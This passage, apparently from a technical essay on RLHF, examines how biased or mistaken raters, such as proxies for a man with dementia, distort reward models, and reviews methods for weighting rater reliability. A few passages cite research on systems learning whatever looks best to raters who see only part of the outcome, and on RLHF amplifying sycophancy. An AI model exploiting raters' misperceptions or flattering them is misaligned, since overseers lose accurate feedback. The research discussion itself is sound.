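The score difference that best fits this share is ln(0.408/0.592), or about −0.37, so the reward model scores the quiet afternoon higher even though the man prefers singing.

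Collecting more data narrows the confidence interval but does not correct the bias. With 100 labels, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.77 to 0.02, so an analyst might still suspect that the two replies are equally good. With 10,000 labels, it runs from −0.41 to −0.33, which looks like strong evidence that they are not.

Now suppose the other labels come from people who share the man's preference but choose erratically, with a β of 0.25. They still pick A 56% of the time.

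| Source of the labels | Labels favouring A | Score difference learned |
|---|---|---|
| The man himself (β = 1) | 73% | 1.00 |
| Noisy self-raters (β = 0.25) | 56% | 0.25 |
| 30% the man, 70% noisy self-raters | 61% | 0.46 |
| 30% the man, 70% biased proxies | 41% | −0.37 |
| Biased proxies only | 27% | −1.00 |

Noise shrinks the difference but doesn't reverse it, so a larger sample can make up for it. Ruling out an even split takes about 250 labels from noisy self-raters, compared with about 15 from the man himself. A developer can pay for 250 labels, but no number of labels would correct the 30/70 mixture with biased proxies.

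When proxies supply 70% of the labels, the model prefers B only if they undervalue A by more than about 1.4 points. The two-point bias is an assumption, and a realistic figure could be much smaller.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved more generally that preference learning ranks replies correctly in the long run if the errors are independent and follow the same distribution for every reply, and that distribution isn't too unusual. The proxies' error doesn't meet the same-distribution condition because it affects outings but not quiet afternoons.

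Experiments also suggest that reward models tolerate a lot of random error. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced some training labels with random ones and tested the resulting models on clean data. Accuracy on one benchmark was 80% with a quarter of the labels randomised, 76% with half and 72% with three-quarters. A systematic shift in the ratings also did little harm, but this shift changed how raters used a graded scale rather than which kind of reply they favoured.

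In practice, however, noise can do harm. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) warns that reward models tend to memorise mistaken labels. It used the software Cleanlab to flag suspect labels in several public datasets, and the share flagged ranged from 1.4% to 48%. Such software generally looks for labels to which a model trained on the other data assigns a low probability. In the pooled data about Saturday afternoons, those would be the man's own labels, so a developer who cleaned the data this way could make the bias worse.

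### Raters under strain

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stress could give paid raters a shared bias. By a rater's state they mean the person's current condition, including mood and attention, rather than stable traits such as culture or values. They propose that raters who work for long periods under distressing conditions may come to favour replies that offer immediate, unconditional comfort. Their formula for the effect on the labels is:

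p̄ = p₀ + fδ

Here p₀ is the probability that an unstrained rater prefers a given reply, f is the fraction of labels that come from strained raters, δ is the change that strain makes to that probability, and p̄ is the resulting share of labels favouring the reply. If unstrained raters are evenly split between two replies, and strain affects 20% of the labels and makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to prefer the comforting one, that reply's share of labels rises from 50% to 53%. The reward model then scores it about 0.12 higher than the other reply. The formula also fits the singing-group example, with p₀ = 0.731, f = 0.7 and δ = −0.462.

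The shift would remain even if the raters did not influence one another, as long as strain pushed them all the same way. If raters who share an employer and a workload also make similar errors, their labels contain less information than the same number of labels from independent raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, would be worth only about 48 independent raters. This correlation makes the shift harder to measure but does not change its expected size.

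This is a hypothesis and a plan for an audit, with no evidence yet that the effect occurs. The values of f, δ and the correlation are illustrative. The evidence of strain comes mainly from moderators of harmful content rather than from people who compare an assistant's replies. One of the main predictions, that raters increasingly prefer validating replies as they see more distressing material, can be tested only with companies' private records. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan a pilot study to compare three training stages of a public model, Tulu 3 8B, on 200 prompts. The pilot would check whether their measures of emotional style work, but it couldn't show that raters' stress caused any difference.

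The link between carers' burden and their ratings of quality of life in dementia is only a loose parallel. Those carers had a personal stake in what they were rating, and their results don't show how a tired contractor would choose between two replies.

The formula is useful even if the hypothesis about strain is wrong, because it applies to any shared bias. It also shows why a common quality check would miss such a bias. Developers often test a reward model on labels they held back from training, but if those labels come from the same raters, they contain the same bias. In the singing-group example, a model that wrongly prefers the quiet afternoon would score higher on this test, matching 59% of the held-back labels, than a model that correctly prefers singing, which would match 41%.

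### From a small difference to a habit

The next stage of training can enlarge the effect of a learned difference of −0.37. Suppose the original language model gives each of the two replies half the time. Training towards the reward model multiplies the odds of B over A by exp(0.37/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. If λ is 1, the trained model recommends the quiet afternoon 59% of the time. If λ is 0.1, it does so 98% of the time. These figures assume that training reaches the ideal solution, which real training only approximates.

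Some systems instead use the reward model to choose among several drafts, returning the one that scores highest, a method called best-of-N. With eight drafts, each equally likely to recommend singing or a quiet afternoon, the system would recommend singing only if all eight drafts did, or one time in 256. A learned difference of −0.01 would have the same effect as −0.37, provided that every quiet-afternoon draft scored above every singing draft.

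The outcome also depends on the original model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that optimisation makes a behaviour more common when it correlates with higher reward among the original model's replies. More precisely, the behaviour must correlate with an exponential function of the reward, so a few very high scores can matter more than the average. If the original model almost never recommends a quiet afternoon, a moderate bias in the reward towards that recommendation will still leave it rare.

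### Why rater identities matter

A developer who sees that 41% of anonymous labels favour singing can't tell how the raters differ. Every rater might lean slightly towards the quiet afternoon, or 30% might clearly prefer singing and 70% clearly prefer the quiet afternoon, and both populations would produce the same data.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that more data doesn't resolve this ambiguity. The paper assumes that raters belong to different types, each with its own scores, and that the probability of a choice varies continuously with the score difference. Without information about the raters, no method can always recover the ranking of replies by average score across types. The paper also shows that no method in a broad class, which covers most practical ways of fitting a model, can use anonymous labels to consistently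 estimate how much raters vary.

Linking two labels from each rater is enough to estimate that variation. Suppose each rater compares the two suggestions twice and doesn't remember the first answer. If every rater leans slightly towards the quiet afternoon, choosing singing with probability 0.408, about 17% will choose singing both times (0.408²). If the population is divided 30/70, about 21% will, because the people who like singing tend to choose it again. The developer needs a record that the two labels came from the same person, but not the person's name.

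*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) reports that many open preference datasets don't release rater identities. For one of them, HelpSteer2, the researchers used each annotation's index number in place of a rater identity. They found systematic differences between annotations with different index numbers, but did not expect the numbers to identify the real raters.

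Anonymous labels also lose information about how much each person cares. Suppose the man loves his singing group, so he rates A four points above B. He now picks A 98% of the time instead of 73%. The proxies still pick it 27% of the time, and 48% of the pooled labels favour A. The model learns a difference of −0.07, although the raters' differences average +0.5. Once someone nearly always picks A, caring more can hardly change the labels.

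Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a standard reward model fitted to pooled labels ranks replies by their average chance of beating the other replies, a voting rule known as the Borda count. In their example, most users of a college-admissions assistant have high incomes and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students. The reward model learns to rank information about the grant low, even though the grant matters a great deal to the minority who qualify.

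The ranking can then depend on which other replies the developer includes. Shirali and colleagues describe a case with two equally common types of rater who disagree about which of two replies is better. Raising a third reply's share of the sample from 2% to 4% reverses the ranking of the first two, even with unlimited data. A developer could therefore change whether an assistant appears to prefer independence or caution by adding a few bland replies to the comparisons, even if no rater's preferences change.

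Information about raters can improve a reward model. Shirali and colleagues relabelled a public dataset using three invented types of rater, one preferring long text, one short and one medium-length. A reward model trained on anonymous labels agreed with the average score across types in 89.6% of test cases. When the researchers drew labels from all three types until the three matched, and trained on that shared label, agreement rose to 93.9%. The gain is modest, and real raters don't fall neatly into three types.

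For feedback about someone with dementia, the most useful thing to record would be whether each label came from the person, a relative or a member of staff. The developer could then see that self-labels imply a difference of +1 and proxy labels −1, but would still need outside evidence to decide which is correct, as with any two informants. The developer also has to choose what to estimate. Liu and colleagues list an average across raters, a separate score for each group, a personalised score and a compromise that is robust to disagreement. An average is a poor choice for estimating what this man enjoys on Saturdays when 70% of the labels come from proxies.

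### When the assumed model of a person is slightly wrong

A developer might respond by modelling the raters' biases, but any such model will be imperfect. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how much a small mistake in the model matters. Their work concerns inferring what people value from demonstrations of what they do, rather than from comparisons between replies.

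Hong and colleagues found a worst-case result for tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any such task and any set of observed actions, there could be a person whose behaviour is as close as one likes to the assumed model in every situation, but whose values the computer gets badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible.

The proof changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the dataset. Those actions are a tiny part of a continuous range, so the change hardly affects behaviour overall, but it completely changes which values best explain them. Hong and colleagues think such a person is unlikely to exist, because someone who often presses the pedal to exactly 0.370 should also sometimes press it to 0.371.

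They then proved, more reassuringly, that the expected squared error in the inferred values is at most proportional to the error in the assumed model, provided that behaviour satisfies a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if making a goal more valuable has made some action less likely, raising the goal's value further must not make that action likely again. Many natural biases seem to satisfy this condition, although Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that doesn't. The result also assumes that a correct model of the person would identify a unique set of values.

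In one experiment, simulated people crossed a grid where each move had a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction. They underestimated this chance, an "illusion of control" similar to overrating one's own abilities. As a result, they headed past dangerous squares to a distant goal when they should have stopped at a safer one nearby. A computer that assumed they understood the risk misjudged how much they valued the goal, but its error grew only gradually as theirs did.

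Hong and colleagues also collected demonstrations from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad. The more closely the assumed model matched their real behaviour, the more accurately the computer inferred where they were trying to land. There was no sign that a small error in the model caused a large error in the inference. However, the computer had to infer only one number in each of these tasks, which is far simpler than learning what makes a good reply.

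In the singing-group example, too, the error grows gradually with the bias. If the proxies undervalued outings by only 0.1 points, the model would learn a difference of 0.93 instead of 1. The two-point bias distorts the learned difference so much because it is large and most raters share it. Better models of raters are therefore worth having, but Hong and colleagues' result offers little reassurance to a developer who treats a large bias as noise.

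### How a false belief produces a wrong label

A careful rater with good values can still give a bad label by mistaking what happened. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which people judged videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but seemed, from the camera's angle, to be holding it. The raters approved because they mistakenly believed the hand had grasped the ball, which they were right to consider good.

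*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) warned that treating people's persistent false beliefs as random error can lead to wrong conclusions about what they value, even if the resulting model predicts their choices well. More labels don't solve this problem. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) proved that, even with unlimited comparisons from a rater who sees only part of what happens, standard RLHF favours whatever looks best to that rater.

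A rater's beliefs about what will happen next also affect what a reward model learns. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a person who wants a robot to reach treasure on a grid as quickly as possible. The person wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right, next to the treasure, and so prefers it to go left. A reward model fitted on the assumption that the person understands the grid will assign value to the left-hand edge itself.

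Marklund and Van Roy avoid this by modeling each path with both the reward collected so far and the person's own estimate of what will follow, which keeps false beliefs in the estimate separate from the goals in the reward. They proved that this can recover the person's goals even when the estimate is wrong, as long as some reward function expresses those goals and the person judges every path using the same beliefs about the future. The second assumption may be hard to meet in dementia, because a person's view of their own abilities may change briefly after they fail a task.

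*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) focuses on raters' beliefs about an agent's ability. In its main example, a self-driving car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The short road is better for an excellent driver but worse for a poor one. A rater who overestimates the car's ability will prefer the short road, and training on that label may produce a car that drives off the cliff.

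Their model keeps the logistic form of Bradley-Terry but scores each action by what the rater thinks the car can do afterwards. Suppose a risky road earns one point if the car then drives well and loses one if it doesn't, while the safe road earns nothing. A rater who thinks the car will drive well 80% of the time expects 0.6 points from the risky road and prefers it. If the car actually drives well 30% of the time, the risky road is worth −0.4 points.

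Dandekar and colleagues also proved that if the rater misjudges the value of an action by δ, the trained system loses at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ sets how much future rewards count. With γ = 0.9, the loss is at most ten times the rater's error. The proof assumes noiseless labels on single steps and a system that stores a separate decision for every situation and follows every label. A language model shares what it learns across situations, so one false belief could affect many replies, and the limit doesn't cover that.

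In a simulated grid with cliffs, the system usually scored highest when the rater had accurate beliefs about its abilities. When the system moved at random half the time, it scored −7.36 with a rater who knew this and −8.45 with one who expected flawless control. Underestimating the system also lowered its score. A perfectly controlled system scored 7.92 with an accurate rater and 3.47 with one who expected it to move at random half the time. The one exception was a system that moved at random 10% of the time, which did better with raters who expected flawless control.

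They then tested whether people's labels depend on such beliefs. They randomly assigned 259 participants to watch a video of a car driving safely, a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, or no video. Participants then compared 15 pairs of clips, each showing a faster and a more cautious way of driving the same route. All the driving in the clips was legal.

After attention checks and balancing, the analysis covered 46 people in each group. Those who had seen the crashes chose cautious driving more often than those who had seen safe driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. Leaving ties aside, a random person from the crash group would be more cautious than a random person from the safe-driving group about 65% of the time. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

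The study is reasonable evidence that beliefs about ability can change labels, but it has weaknesses. The checks removed more than 40% of the participants, and the analysis used only extremely confident answers. The crash video may also have made people more nervous about driving in general. However, participants who had seen the video wrote more critical comments about the car's skills, which suggests that it changed their view of the car.

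### A man who overrates his own abilities

The beliefs in that study were about the system the raters were helping to train, while the father's belief in the medication case is about himself. Applying the model to him is an analogy, but a fairly close one, because the value of the advice depends on what the person following it can do.

Suppose the father cares about two things. Taking the right tablets every day is worth three points to him, and managing without help is worth one. He believes he would take the right tablets with or without his daughter's checks, so he values the reply telling him to manage alone at four points and the reply suggesting a pill organiser and weekly checks at three. He prefers the first reply 73% of the time.

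Now suppose a practical test shows that he would take the right tablets on only half the days if he managed alone, and every day with the checks. By his own values, managing alone is worth 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 points and accepting the checks is still worth three, so the reply he rejects serves his aims better. A reward model trained on his labels would still learn that telling him to manage alone is one point better, and an assistant trained with that model might give the same advice to other people who can't manage alone.

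Lang and Forré propose treating feedback as a judgment of what the rater believed was happening. The father's thumbs-up would then count in favour of managing alone successfully, rather than managing alone and missing half his tablets. This requires knowing what he believes, and even then his values may remain partly ambiguous. He thinks he will take the right tablets under either reply, so his choice shows that he values independence but not how much he values taking the right tablets.

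Lang and Forré show that the ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs vary enough across the examples. A developer could ask the father about a neighbour who lives alone and misses half his tablets. The father isn't mistaken about the neighbour's situation, so if he says the neighbour should accept help, his answer shows how he weighs safety against independence there. But people may apply different standards to themselves than to their neighbours, so his answer wouldn't settle how he weighs them in his own case.

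Another approach is to correct the rater's false belief and ask again. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) reports that students' preferences about their education changed when researchers corrected the students' mistaken theories. This may work less well for someone with impaired insight, who could accept a test result and forget it by the next day. It also requires confidence that the correction is right, and carers often underestimate what people with dementia can do. If the daughter thinks her father would take his tablets correctly one day in ten, when he would manage nine days in ten, her thumbs-down could also reflect sound values and a false belief.

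The father's preference for managing alone doesn't prove that he is mistaken. Imagine another father who knows he would miss his tablets on half the days but values independence at 2.5 points. Managing alone is worth 1.5 + 2.5 = 4 points to him and accepting the checks is worth 3, so he too prefers to manage alone 73% of the time. His labels would look the same as those of the man who overrates himself, but "correcting" them would override what he wants. Asking each man how often he expects to take his tablets correctly would tell them apart.

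## Weighting raters by their estimated reliability

Questioning each rater separately takes time, so developers with thousands of labels usually estimate reliability from the labels themselves and use those estimates to decide how much weight each rater or label gets in training. Most of these methods treat disagreement with other raters, or with a model trained on their labels, as evidence of error. This works when one rater in a group is careless or hostile. But when two proxies share a bias, these methods can give the least weight to the person whose preferences the developer wants to learn.

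### One number for each rater

The smallest change to the Bradley-Terry model is to give each rater k a separate rationality parameter:

P_k(A over B) = σ(β_k(r_A − r_B))

Training estimates each rater's β_k and the scores together. The more closely rater k's choices follow the scores, the higher β_k is and the more influence the rater's labels have; if the choices look random, β_k falls towards zero and the labels have little effect on the scores. But the scores come from everybody's labels, so a low β_k shows only that rater k departs from the general pattern.

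Crowd-BT, which Chen, Bennett and colleagues introduced in 2013, instead estimates the probability q_k that a rater reports the preference the scores imply rather than its opposite. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give the formula as:

P_k(A over B) = q_kσ(r_A − r_B) + (1 − q_k)σ(r_B − r_A)

The two formulas differ most on easy comparisons. A rater with a low but positive β almost always picks the better reply when the gap between the scores is large enough, whereas a rater with a q of 0.8 picks the worse one about one time in five regardless of the gap. A low β therefore suits a rater who struggles with fine distinctions, and a low q suits one who sometimes clicks the wrong button.

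A number fitted in this way need not measure reliability at all. For *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues asked eight practising clinicians to rate five possible answers to each of 57 ambiguous questions about psychiatric triage and documentation. They gave each clinician an offset γ and a slope α:

P(i over j) = σ(γ + α(r_i − r_j))

The slope has the same mathematical role as β, but Lamparth and colleagues assumed that most differences between the clinicians were legitimate, since some experts apply stricter criteria than others. The labels would look the same if the clinicians with shallow slopes were less careful.

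### Accuracy estimated from agreement

Dawid and Skene published a method in 1979 for estimating raters' accuracy when nobody knows the correct answers. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* applies it to preference labels in a system called RGPO. Each rater j has a table C_j, whose entry C_j(t, y) is the probability of giving label y when the true preference is t. Both can be "A", "B" or "tie". The procedure starts from a provisional set of tables and estimates the true preference in each comparison:

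P(t given the labels) ∝ π_t × C_1(t, y_1) × C_2(t, y_2) × …

Here π_t is the overall frequency of true preference t. The procedure then recalculates each rater's table from those estimates and repeats both steps until the estimates converge. A rater's reliability is the average of the table's diagonal entries, where the label matches the estimated truth. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that raters' errors are independent of one another given the true preference.

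RGPO also gives less weight to comparisons on which reliable raters disagree. If five equally reliable raters split three to two, the comparison gets a weight of about 0.51 at the standard setting, compared with 0.88 if they all agree. The weight never falls below 0.5, but RGPO drops a comparison if the estimated truth is a tie.

The researchers tested RGPO on MultiPref, a public dataset with 10,461 comparisons and 227 annotators. Adding RGPO to direct preference optimization (DPO) raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark from 43.7% to 46.6%. With Qwen2.5-7B as the base model, the win rate fell slightly, from 78.2% to 77.1%. Most results improved across other training methods and benchmarks. The gains seem to depend on the reliability estimates, because weighting contested comparisons without them gave 42.5% on Arena-Hard, a little worse than ordinary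 DPO.

These benchmarks measure the general quality of a model's answers, so they don't show whether the annotators with low scores were wrong. Many of the lowest-scoring annotators got those scores because they had labelled too few comparisons for a stable estimate. A person with dementia who tires after a few questions could get a low score for the same reason. RGPO also raised the share of comparisons classed as ties from 12% to 29%, so it discarded more of the cases where people disagreed.

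The Dawid-Skene tables are useful when errors run mostly in one direction. For example, a proxy may often mistake a wish to go out for a wish to stay in, but rarely the reverse. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation in which raters' errors depended on the correct answer. With three labels per item, Dawid-Skene recovered 88.1% of the correct answers, while majority voting and a vote weighted by each rater's overall reliability both recovered 79.4%. However, the simulated raters erred independently of one another.

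Other methods also check whether raters agree with themselves. EffiARA, a tool described in *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025), combines how well each annotator agrees with their own earlier labels and how well they agree, on average, with other annotators. This catches random clicking, but not a mistake that someone makes consistently.

### Two proxies against one person

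Suppose a father, his daughter and a nurse each answer 100 questions about what he would enjoy. These are questions of taste, so his answers are right by definition. The daughter and the nurse both underestimate how much he likes company, so both give the opposite answer to his on the same 40 questions. All three agree on the other 60.

The majority always sides with the proxies, so a developer who scores raters by their agreement with the majority gives the daughter and the nurse 100% and the father 60%. A common rule weights each vote by ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the rater's estimated accuracy. The father's vote would get a weight of 0.41, while each proxy's would get 4.6 even if the developer capped their accuracy at 99%.

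Dawid-Skene gives the same result. A simplified version with two possible answers and one accuracy, p, per rater is enough to show this. Let a = 2p − 1, so that a is 1 for a rater who is always right, 0 for one who guesses and −1 for one who is always wrong. If errors are independent, the share of questions on which two raters agree, minus the share on which they disagree, equals the product of their a's. The father and each proxy agree on 60 questions and disagree on 40, so their product is 0.2. The proxies always agree with each other, so their product is 1. Multiplying the father's two products and dividing by the proxies' product gives his a², which is 0.2 × 0.2/1 = 0.04. His a is therefore 0.2, and his estimated accuracy is 60%.

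The true explanation is that the father is always right and each proxy is right 60% of the time, but the labels are very improbable under that explanation if the proxies err independently, as the model assumes. Independent proxies would share only about 16 of their 40 errors, so sharing all 40 would be extremely unlikely. Under the model's assumptions, the labels are about 10²⁹ times more probable if the proxies are right. With more questions, the model would assign an even higher probability to the wrong answer.

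The method works if the proxies err independently. The majority is then wrong on only the 16 questions where both proxies err, so the father scores higher than the proxies. The table shows how his lead disappears as the proxies share more of their errors.

| Errors the proxies share, out of 40 each | Father's agreement with the majority | Each proxy's agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 16 (independent errors) | 84% | 76% |
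| 20 | 80% | 80% |
| 30 | 70% | 90% |
| 40 (identical errors) | 60% | 100% |

The father falls behind once the proxies share more than 20 errors, which corresponds to a correlation of only 0.17 between their mistakes.

Real relatives and nurses differ more than the pair in the example. In the English care-home study by Robertson and colleagues, staff and family ratings were only weakly correlated, and family members were more likely than staff to rate a resident's quality of life as poor. But both groups gave higher ratings to residents with fewer neuropsychiatric symptoms, so some of the same things probably influenced them. Staff and relatives also both tend to rate residents' quality of life lower than the residents do.

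These figures don't show how often proxies misjudge the same preference. Part of the correlation reflects real differences between residents, and a constant bias shared by all proxies wouldn't affect it. Still, a small amount of shared error is enough to put the father behind.

### Reversing a rater's labels

Hosseini and colleagues allow a rater's weight to be negative. Their method, TriTrust-PBRL, uses the same formula as a separate β for each rater, but with a trust value α_k that can fall below zero:

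P_k(A over B) = σ(α_k(R_A − R_B))

Here R is the learned reward. When α_k is positive, the method treats the rater's labels as informative, and when it is near zero, those labels have little effect. When α_k is negative, the method learns from the reversed labels. If a saboteur always picks the worse option, reversing those choices recovers information that a filter would discard.

The labels alone can't show which raters are saboteurs, because flipping the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Hosseini and colleagues choose between these two solutions by starting with equal trust in every rater and every reward difference at zero. The first training step then follows the majority, and later steps raise trust in the raters who agree with it.

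The tests used simulated experts, some reliable and some adversarial, meaning that they tended to choose the worse option. With three reliable experts and one adversarial expert, the method learned the right direction in all 200 runs. With one reliable expert and three adversarial ones, it failed in all 200. With ten experts, it succeeded about 99% of the time when reliable experts outnumbered adversarial ones and did no better than chance when the numbers were equal.

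The method also helped simulated robots learn. When one of four experts was adversarial, it reached a success rate of about 85% on a task of sweeping an object into a target. A standard method that weighted all four experts equally stayed near zero.

In the father's case, the proxies are the larger side. Suppose the learned reward favours the proxies' choice by one point on every question. The trust value that best fits the father's answers then depends on how many questions the proxies get wrong:

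| Questions the shared bias reverses | Father's agreement with the proxies | Father's trust value |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60% | 0.41 |
| 50 | 50% | 0 |
| 60 | 40% | −0.41 |

The method assigns him less trust when the proxies know him less well. At 60 reversed questions, the model treats his choice of the singing group as weak evidence that he would rather stay at home. Hosseini and colleagues warn that negative trust is appropriate only when raters share an underlying objective, because otherwise it could override a minority's valid preferences.

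### Weights for single comparisons

A rater may be reliable on most questions and wrong on a few, so some methods give each comparison its own weight. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, model the probability of seeing the reported label as:

wp + (1 − w)(1 − p)

Here p is the probability the model being trained assigns to the label matching the true preference. The label counts in full when w = 1 and has no effect when w = 0.5, and when w = 0, training uses the opposite label. The method begins with ordinary DPO and then lowers w for labels that the resulting model strongly contradicts. A penalty keeps the other labels at full weight.

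Luo and colleagues also calculated how accurately any method could detect a reversed label from a single annotation. If a label is as likely to be reversed as not and the true scores differ by d, even someone who knew those scores would misjudge it with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|). The man in the earlier example rates the singing group one point above a quiet afternoon, so the error probability is 27%. With a four-point difference, it is about 2%.

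In their main language-model test, they reversed 10% to 30% of 19,852 labels at random and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. They compared each resulting model with one trained by ordinary DPO on the original labels, so a 50% win rate would mean the two were equally good. When ordinary DPO was trained on the altered labels, its win rate fell from 45.9% with 10% reversed to 34.5% with 30% reversed. The weighted method scored 53.4% and 55.1%, about the same as PLC-DPO, a competing method. It did this even though it found only about 30% of the reversed labels, and at least half the labels it flagged were ones the researchers had not reversed.

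Random reversals are easier to correct than reversals that follow a pattern. In a separate simulation, Luo and colleagues tied the reversals to a feature unrelated to the true preference. Their weighting method reduced the overall error from 0.67 to 0.53 but did little to correct the direction of what the model learned. The angle between the learned and true preferences fell only from 0.59 to 0.57, whereas training on correct labels gave an angle of 0.15.

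Luo and colleagues' guarantees require the initial model to point in roughly the right direction. The older *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024), by Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, adds a correction to the score difference in each suspect comparison. Its guarantee requires the share of wrong labels to shrink toward zero as the dataset grows. If biased proxies supply 70% of the labels, neither condition is likely to hold. Both methods would then tend to treat the person's own labels as errors, as label-cleaning software would.

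### An AI judge that looks for bias

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, look for evidence of error outside the pattern of votes. An AI judge reads the prompt, both responses and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The method then sets β for that comparison:

β = σ(k(θ − D))

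The threshold θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. For example, with θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98 and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02. Because D depends on the response the rater chose, a rater who avoids a common trap keeps full influence.

The researchers used questions designed to provoke biases such as the gambler's fallacy, and simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. The original model gave the unbiased answer to 42.4% of 2,900 test questions. Training on the simulated preferences with a fixed β of 1 lowered this to 1.8%, while training with the adjusted β raised it to 67.6%. When five labels in six were biased, the adjusted method still reached 53.5%.

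Unlike the agreement-based methods, this one succeeded when most of the labels were wrong. Three biased labels with a β of 0.1 start with less combined influence on the scores than one unbiased label with a β of 1. But the method depends heavily on how accurately the judge detects bias. Performance improved by over 80 percentage points for all 21 types of bias that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point for the four types where its accuracy was below 55%.

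The researchers also used some known answers. They used 20 annotated examples of each bias to find the types of bias on which the judge's scores pointed the wrong way, and reversed its scores for those types. They also chose k and θ on a validation set with known answers.

This approach could work for the father if his error were visible in the text, such as a belief that missing a tablet on Monday makes him less likely to miss one on Tuesday. It is much less useful for deciding whether he can manage his medicines, because the judge hasn't seen him do it. A judge might label his confidence "overconfidence bias" just because he has dementia. The approach can't detect errors in his taste in music or company, because there is no correct answer. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism when an AI model overrides explicit feedback, and defend the method only where psychological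 experiments show that people choose less rationally.

### Why accurate weights may not be enough

The agreement-based methods assume that raters make independent errors around one shared truth. Both parts of that assumption can fail in the father's case, because his proxies may share errors, and a label about comfort may not measure the same thing as a label about safety.

Knowing each rater's exact accuracy doesn't solve the problem of shared errors. Suppose a developer knows that the father is right 85% of the time and each of five proxies is right 60% of the time. The usual voting weights are 1.73 for the father and 0.41 for each proxy, so five proxies who agree outvote him by 2.03 to 1.73. But if the five always give the same answer, they provide no more information than one proxy and should count for 0.41 in total.

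Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, give an example in which this kind of double counting leads to near-certainty in the wrong answer. They also prove that adding judges may not help. In one of their cases, each judge is better than chance, but sometimes all the judges make the same error. A method that assumes independence treats their agreement as decisive evidence, and its error rate never approaches zero, however many judges vote.

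One solution is to estimate how strongly each pair of judges tends to agree and allow for it when counting votes. This improved on the older methods when six AI models judged relevance, toxicity and summaries. It would also stop the daughter and the nurse from counting as two independent votes. That still leaves one proxy's view against one self-report, and the labels alone aren't enough to determine which is right.

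### Anchor questions

Outside evidence can come from anchor questions, which have known answers and are mixed in with the ordinary ones. Companies that manage data labelling often call them golden questions. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that the answers to these questions should be certain and that the questions should look like the rest of the task. In an experiment with 90 annotators, they compared realistic anchors with obvious attention checks such as "Please select the first option". Annotators who passed either type were more accurate on the remaining questions than those who failed, but the difference was larger for the realistic anchors.

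Liu, Cai and colleagues use as anchors the comparisons about which an existing reward model is most certain. This is a sensible way to catch careless workers, but it could hide a shared bias. The father and his proxies agree on 60 of the 100 questions, and a reward model trained on all their labels would be most certain about those. If the developer drew the anchors from those questions, the proxies would score 100%. They would score only about 60% on anchors chosen at random from all 100 questions and marked against the father's own answers.

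On questions of taste, the known answers should therefore be the father's own, preferably ones he has given more than once, and on questions of ability they should come from a practical test. Scoring proxies against self-reports could change which proxy a developer trusts. In a Japanese survey of home care that included 382 people with dementia, Sakka, Igarashi and colleagues (2020) found that nurses' ratings followed people's own reports of their quality of life more closely than relatives' ratings did.

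A few anchors give only a rough estimate of a proxy's reliability. If a proxy is right 60% of the time, the margin of error is about 21 percentage points with 20 anchors and 10 points with 100. Answering 100 questions might take someone with dementia several short sessions.

Once the developer knows a group's error rates, it is possible to correct their labels even if they all make the same mistakes. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) gives the relationship for two possible answers:

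share of labels = a + (b − a) × true share

Suppose anchors show that proxies choose "outing" for 50% of people who would like one (b) and for 10% of people who would not (a). If proxies choose "outing" for 30% of a new group, the true share who would like one is (0.30 − 0.10)/(0.50 − 0.10), or 50%. This calculation assumes that the proxies' error rates are the same in the new group, but it doesn't require their errors to be independent. It estimates how many people would like an outing but can't identify them.

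### Different subjects, different raters

A single reliability score can hide large differences between topics. Suppose the father is right on all 50 questions about his tastes but only 20 of 50 about his practical abilities, while his daughter is right on 30 of the taste questions and 40 of the ability questions. Both are right on 70 of the 100 questions, so a single score would weight them equally. Separate weights for each topic would favour him on taste and her on ability.

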